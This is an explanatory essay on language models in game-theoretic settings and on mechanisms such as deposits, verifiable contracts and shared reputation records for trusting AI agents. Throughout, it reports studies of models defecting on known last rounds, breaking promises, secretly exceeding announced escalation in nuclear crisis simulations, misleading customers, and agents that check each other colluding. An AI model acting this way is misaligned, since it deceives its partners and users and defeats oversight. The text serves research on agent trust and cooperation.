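To test whether a shorter future changes a model's behaviour, researchers need to vary how long the game is likely to last while keeping the payoffs the same. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did this using a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini played against each other and against ten simple programs, such as tit for tat. Before each move, the researchers told the models the chance that the game would end after that round and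 had them explain their choice.

With these payoffs, betrayal gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points in each later round if the partner never forgives. The table compares the expected loss with how often the two models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected further rounds | Expected loss from betrayal | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
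| 10% | 9 | 18 points | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 3 | 6 points | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 2/3 of a point | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved much as Axelrod's condition predicts. It mostly cooperated when the expected loss was larger than the gain, and almost never did when the loss was smaller. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in the shortest games than in the longest.

In the short games, Gemini nearly always defected on its opening move, so it was not simply retaliating. It cooperated on 2.2 per cent of its moves. When a game has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the opponent has done anything.

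The tournaments had five phases, and after each one the more successful players became more numerous. In the short games, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, and by the fourth Gemini held 17 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini averaged almost as many points per move as Gemini over the whole tournament, 2.17 against 2.21, but the selection rule magnified score differences within each phase.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two other language models examine a tenth of the explanations. Gemini mentioned the length of the game in about 95 per cent of its explanations and GPT-4o mini in about 76 per cent. When the game's chance of ending was 25 per cent, Gemini cooperated in 62.5 per cent of cases where its explanation mentioned the length of the game and 81.6 per cent where it didn't. GPT-4o mini sometimes mentioned the length but concluded that it should cooperate. In one of the short games, it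 noted the 75 per cent chance of ending and kept cooperating to build trust in case there was another round.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drives the models' choices. The explanations are weak evidence for that, because a model may cite the horizon to justify a defection it would have made anyway. Gemini's change of behaviour between tournaments is better evidence that it responds to the horizon, although they ran each tournament only once.

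### When the models know the last round

When a game ends at random, players don't know which round is the last, so they can't plan to exploit it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested models in games with a known ending, using a prompt which said that they would play ten rounds with the same player. The most advanced models played several cooperation games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against fixed programs such as tit for tat.

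Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 per cent in round 9, but never in round 10. Its explanations often mentioned trust and reputation until round 9, then switched to words like "defect". Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and did so 57 per cent of the time in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated, so its cooperation could not fall much at the end of the game.

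The study treats Claude's 57 per cent cooperation rate as a possible sign that it values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that Claude may just not have applied backward induction. The fall from nearly 100 per cent may also have little to do with the game ending. Over all rounds, Claude cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. If 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, these rates alone would produce 57 per cent cooperation in round 10. Claude could have treated the last round like any other and cooperated less because many of its opponents had already defected.

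Gemini's sudden drop to zero is much harder to explain that way, because the fixed programs would not all have defected in round 9. The timing of the drop also made sense against some of them, such as tit for tat. In the standard dilemma, a player who defects against tit for tat only in round 10 scores 32 points, while one who starts in round 9 scores 30, the same as one who never defects.

Gemini therefore had no reason to start defecting earlier against such a program. The students in Bielefeld did so to defect before their opponents, but tit for tat never defects first. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro might push each other to defect earlier, but the study paired models with each other only in a separate set of 16 mostly cheaper models. The most advanced models also played only one game of each type against each opponent, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences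 between models.

A model can also respond to the type of ending without tracking which round it is in. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the Qwen 2.5 family of open models in a game where four players each receive 20 tokens a round. Each token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. The group gains 0.6 tokens, but the contributor loses 0.6, so a selfish player contributes nothing unless it expects others to reciprocate later.

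The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a known length. But when Teo told it that it was playing the last round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. The smaller models did not respond even to the type of ending. Human contributions in Teo's comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' stayed flat or rose slightly.

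Teo concludes that the large model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation but did not reason backwards from the last round. Testing a model in games with and without a fixed end therefore isn't enough to show whether it will betray a partner on the last turn. The failure to reason backwards may be limited to older or smaller models, since Gemini 3 Pro clearly reacted to round 10.

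Models that don't know when a game will end may not cooperate less as it goes on. In the 15-round dilemmas of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, players saw the current round number but not the total, and average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent to the end.

Late defection has appeared in other games too. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of a ten-round, three-player game, although some agents in a cooperative condition kept contributing until late. In an example from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose a quantity, and raising one agent's quantity lowers the other's profit. Their combined profit is highest when each chooses 3.75. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent chose 5.25,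 the most profitable response to 4.5.

### Crises with and without a deadline

In these dilemmas, both players can do well. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models a contest closer to Diplomacy, in which only one side can win. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides publicly announced an intended action and secretly chose a real one, which could differ. Nine crises had no stated deadline. In the other twelve, if neither side had won outright by the deadline, the final balance between them decided the winner.

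| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Payne rated actions on a scale up to 1,000, which stood for all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It also did better with a deadline. If it had been equally good at both kinds of game, it would have done this much worse without deadlines only about 3 times in 100. It faced Gemini more often in the deadline games, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because against Claude alone it lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one.

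The deadlines were part of the scenarios, however, so Payne couldn't change one without changing the other. GPT-5.2's games without a deadline mostly concerned alliances or a shift in power between the two states, while its games with a deadline included a fight for a regime's survival and a fear of nuclear attack. A model might escalate in those situations even with unlimited time. Running the same scenario with and without the time limit would separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

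A deadline can also encourage a desperate attack for a reason unrelated to retaliation. A player who will lose when time runs out has nothing to lose by gambling. In Diplomacy games that end in Fall 1907 with a win for the player with the most centres, a player in second place has a similar reason to stab an ally on the last turn, because the deadline and the single-winner rule together make second place a loss.

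GPT-5.2's most dramatic attack fits this explanation. In the regime survival crisis, it was losing to Gemini as the deadline approached. On turn 18, it announced an action rated 350 but took one rated 80. On the next turn, the last, it announced a nuclear campaign rated 725 and chose that action, which a simulated accident then escalated to all-out war. The attack surprised Gemini, which had expected a conventional one because GPT-5.2 so often did less than it announced. A count of broken promises would not include this attack, because GPT-5.2 did what it had announced.

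Claude's deception depended more visibly on the stakes. Its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones went beyond what it had announced. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, because the more aggressive an action is, the more ways there are to announce something milder. Payne interprets the pattern as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later, much like a Diplomacy player who saves lies for important moves.

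One of Claude's largest deceptions came on turn 40 of a crisis against GPT-5.2, when it announced nuclear posturing (rated 175) but threatened a strategic nuclear strike (rated 850). Payne counts that game as open-ended, but its maximum length was 40 turns. If Claude knew about the limit, this was a last-turn betrayal.

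## Agents that meet only once

An AI agent might buy a data set from another agent and never deal with that agent again. The purchase resembles the last turn of a Diplomacy game with a fixed end. But an agent can disappear while its owner stays in business, or come back under a different name, so a single meeting is often less final than it looks.

### When a single meeting is a last turn

Suppose two strangers each start an agent for one trade, give it no lasting name and delete it afterwards. The agents and their owners will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will hear how the trade went. The continuation probability is zero, so fear of retaliation can't deter a breach that brings even a small gain.

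A firm might start a new copy of its agent every week to deal with the same supplier. Each copy meets the supplier's agent only once, but the firm and the supplier keep doing business. If a breach gains the firm 2 points and the supplier then offers terms worth 0.1 points less on every later deal, the gain is gone after 20 deals. This deters an agent only if it takes the firm's later deals into account, and an agent told to get the best result from today's purchase may not.

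Developers have something to lose too, because many owners' agents run on the same model. A customer who catches one copy cheating has reason to distrust the others, though how much is unclear. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading language models played six games of ten rounds each, and the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. A model's good record in one kind of deal may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

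An agent that can return under a new name also has a future, but it can leave its record behind. This is why newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model had to accept poor treatment at first. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) adds that a good record makes cheating more profitable, because clients entrust more to an agent they think well of.

Suppose an agent earns a 5 per cent fee on the money it handles, could steal half of that money, and would then have to spend 10 to start again under a new name. If clients entrust it with 20, it earns 1 by honest work and nets nothing by stealing. If they entrust it with 100, it earns 5 by honest work and nets 40 by stealing. These invented figures leave out the future business a thief gives up, but that loss is small if the agent can rebuild its reputation quickly.

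### One winner and many trades

Diplomacy exaggerates some of the danger, because its single winner gives even successful allies a reason to turn on each other that two traders don't have. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1 and the buyer could get elsewhere for $2. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they could repeat the trade for years. A cheated trader also usually keeps most of their power to retaliate, unlike the victim of a successful stab in Diplomacy.

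Agents that meet only once can be tempted to betray each other even in games without a single winner, such as a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In a trade that benefits both sides, every extra cent for the seller still comes from the buyer.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five language models bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap, with up to six rounds of offers. A price that suited both sides always existed, and the models reached a deal in at least 97.5 per cent of trials under every condition. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. Another model rated the informed agent's honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even against its own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant misleading but technically true.

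Misleading the other side didn't benefit the informed agents, however. They got only 28 to 42 per cent of the gains from trade, because they gave in to ambitious demands from partners who knew less.

Diplomacy also makes betrayal look easier to detect than it often is, because a victim learns of a stab immediately. The buyer of a data set may need months to discover that the seller invented half of it, and by then the seller's agent may no longer exist.

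### What language models do in a single meeting

Recent models mostly defect when they play only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which selfish choices hurt the group, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the models played each game only once, they all defected throughout.

Tewolde and colleagues then tested four changes that can make cooperation rational. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's history, hand their decision to a mediator with publicly known rules, or sign a contract to pay each other depending on what each did. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition led to much less cooperation when partners varied.

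Contracts and mediators can work even when players will not meet again. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. If a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 1.5 points, the defector keeps only 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. A mediator can cooperate on behalf of both players if both use it, and defect on behalf of a player who uses it alone. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so they probably cooperated because the new rules rewarded it.

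In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether nine models kept their promises in six one-shot games. They gave each model a public announcement, told it what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases on average. The rates ranged from 29 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

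Many of these breaches hurt nobody. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go, so a player who promised to stay at home harms nobody by going if there is still room. When a model could gain at the group's expense, it did so 38.4 per cent of the time. The rate may be lower for promises that models make themselves, because the researchers chose these promises and told the models to maximise their own payout.

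A model acting as judge found that most of the agents' explanations for broken promises showed little awareness that they had broken one. In the ten-round games of *When Agents Lie*, more than 90 per cent of breaches in the most deceptive conditions were already in the model's private plan. The difference could be due to repetition or to the method, because models in the ten-round games had to state a private plan before announcing anything.

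Direct comparisons of single and repeated games can be hard to interpret. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that GPT-4o generally cooperated less in ten-round games than in single ones, unless both players had a cooperative personality. But the comparison uses decisions from the final round, so a pair that cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth would count as uncooperative. Payne and Alloui-Cros also found, with GPT-4o mini, that a short future doesn't make every model defect.

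### Honesty without a reward

An agent that kept its promises whatever the incentives would keep them even if it never expected to meet the other party again, but there is little evidence that current training can produce such an agent. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes agents that could benefit a business by misleading its customers. One model deceived customers in 21 per cent of cases before further training, 17 to 18 per cent after training for honesty, and 23 to 25 per cent after training for business results.

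In one example, a customer was owed a card refund for a charging station that arrived without its power adapter. The model made a false claim before the honesty training and issued the refund afterwards. Overall, though, the estimated effect of the training ranged from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of more than 10, so it may have had no effect.

An owner can also train away whatever honesty a model has. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained bargaining agents for profit, the agents got better deals but became less honest. Training a buyer and a seller together favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains.

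How reliable an agent must be depends on what its partner could gain or lose. Relying on a promise is worthwhile if the chance that it is kept, multiplied by the gain, is at least the chance that it is broken, multiplied by the loss. If the gain is 2 and the possible loss is 1, a one-third chance that the promise is kept is enough. If the possible loss is 100, the chance must be about 98 per cent or higher. It is therefore reasonable to rely on an agent that is honest four times out of five for small favours, but not to trust it with savings.

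### Deposits

A deposit puts the punishment inside the deal. Before dealing, an agent hands over something of value to a third party and loses it if it breaks the agreement. Suppose a breach gains 2 points and the third party detects it 80 per cent of the time. A deposit of D then costs a cheat 0.8 × D on average, so it removes the profit from cheating if

0.8 × D ≥ 2, or D ≥ 2.5.

This assumes that an agent that cheats keeps the 2 points even when caught. If the third party can also take back those points, a much smaller deposit may be enough.

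| Chance of detection | Deposit needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Deposit needed if a caught cheat loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 | 18 |

Deposits work well for breaches that are easy to spot, such as a late payment, and badly for hidden ones, such as invented data. Mistakes by the third party also mean that the deposit must be larger. If it wrongly takes 5 per cent of honest agents' deposits, cheating adds only 0.75 × D to an agent's expected loss, so the deposit in the main example has to rise to about 2.67. An honest agent then loses 0.13 points per deal on average, and will decline the deal if it expects to gain less than that.

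The agent also needs something to deposit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests computing time, which an agent would forfeit by violating a contract. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that new agents own nothing, and proposes letting agents pledge their reputation. But an agent on a true last turn loses nothing by forfeiting a reputation it will never use again, so its owner would have to put up the deposit.

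Gatta and colleagues describe a related standard, ERC-8183, which developers proposed in February 2026 for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger). A client pays for a job in advance, an agent does the work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the agent or back to the client. The client and the agent don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the evaluator. If the evaluator is also an agent with no future dealings to protect, it may be open to bribes.

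### Deals that nobody can break

A stricter system prevents breaches instead of punishing them. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must submit a mathematical proof that each action obeys its contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong. In one example, an agent arranging a trip may spend no more than 2,000, disclose information only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. If it hasn't booked three nights and obtained the visa by the deadline, the client automatically gets the money back. This works for conditions that a computer can check, but it would be much harder to write a contract requiring the agent to find a pleasant hotel.

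In 2017, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition held a Diplomacy league in which programs could make deals but not break them, so the league provides a test of what such promises achieve by themselves. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes the rules and one of the entries. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of their programs. A standard module chose every entry's orders and always obeyed the deals. A deal could commit a unit to a particular order in a particular season, or keep several powers out of a province.

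According to *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy*, no negotiating program in the 2017 competition or its 2018 successor did significantly better than a program that didn't negotiate. Betrayal can't be the reason, because the programs couldn't betray each other.

Agent Madoff's design suggests what might have gone wrong. It gave each province a fixed value for the whole game, based on whether the province and its neighbours contained supply centres. When another power asked it to support an attack, half of its willingness depended on whether it needed the unit elsewhere. The rest depended on how strong the requesting power and the target were and how they had previously treated Madoff. None of these factors measured whether the attack would bring Madoff closer to winning. In the formula as Tan prints it, past help from the target even makes Madoff slightly more willing to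 join an attack on it.

The agents built by Kramár and colleagues judged each deal by its effect on their chances of winning, and they gained from binding contracts. Enforcement stops a partner from breaking a deal, but an agent still has to recognise which deals are good.

### Programs that read each other

Unlike human players, computer programs can also base their choice on the text of the other side's program. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two players who each give a program to a shared computer. Each program can read the other before choosing a move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

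With Axelrod's payoffs, each player gets 3 points. If one of them submits anything else, the programs' texts differ and the other program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1 point instead of 3. Retaliation happens on the same turn as the betrayal rather than a later one, so the players can cooperate even if they never meet again.

Tennenholtz proves a similar result for games in general. Programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could get if everyone else tried to minimize their payoff. In ordinary game theory, players usually have to meet repeatedly to support such a wide range of outcomes.

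Oesterheld (2018) points out in *Robust program equilibrium* that the original rule is fragile, because two programs that follow it will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) developed programs that look for a mathematical proof of how the other will behave, so the texts no longer have to match. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe one that defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it. Two copies of this program will each find a proof and cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

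Language models can read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time even without the comments and descriptive class names.

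Programs could still sustain cooperation if they read each other's code less accurately. Suppose each program cooperates if it judges the other to be the same type and otherwise defects, and each judgement is independently correct with probability q. With Axelrod's payoffs, two such programs average 1 + 3q − q² points each, while a program that always defects averages 5 − 4q against one of them. The cooperative program does better if q is above about 63 per cent. At 88 per cent, it averages 2.9 points and the defector 1.5. A traitor could try to write misleading code, but in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, agents told to deceive didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

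It is harder to verify that an agent will run the code it shows. Tennenholtz's shared computer solves this by reading and running the same text, but two agents running on their owners' machines have no such guarantee. A language model's choices also come from a huge set of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules. The model could write a short program and let that program decide, but the program would still have to run on a machine the other side trusts.

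In practice, agents may know only how another agent answers test questions, or which family of models it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemma experiments with this kind of partial information and found that more information led to more cooperation. They see this partly as a warning, because developers sometimes rely on one agent to check another, and the check fails if the two cooperate.

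### Lasting names and shared records

When owners or agents do come back, a shared record can hold them accountable for earlier deals. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, its model version, the payments it may authorise and evidence of its past behaviour. If the operator is named, a new agent from the same firm can't start with a clean record. The model version matters because an old model's good behaviour is weaker evidence about its replacement. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a shared log called Cairn, in which agents look up other agents, tools and data sources before using them and rate them afterwards.

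The largest trial so far is ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed in August 2025 and launched on Ethereum in January 2026. It gives each agent a permanent number and lets clients post public ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines its records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
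| Agents with a valid file and a working service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once suspected fakes are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The rules forbid owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open other accounts and rate them from those. Manipulating a rating typically cost about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations by 1 September 2026, and about as many ratings. All the ratings came from 21,872 addresses, while about 14 times as many addresses had registered an agent.

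Even genuine ratings may not be linked to the person responsible. Gatta and colleagues note that ERC-8004 identifies an agent on the blockchain but not the person or company behind it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends human approval for irreversible transactions and a period in which either side can cancel an expensive deal. These safeguards work even if the agents never meet again, but they slow trade to the pace of human decisions.

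ERC-8004 identities are also transferable. An owner who plans to leave the market can sell a well-rated identity, which gives them a reason to keep promises until the sale. The buyer may want the rating for honest business or for a single theft.
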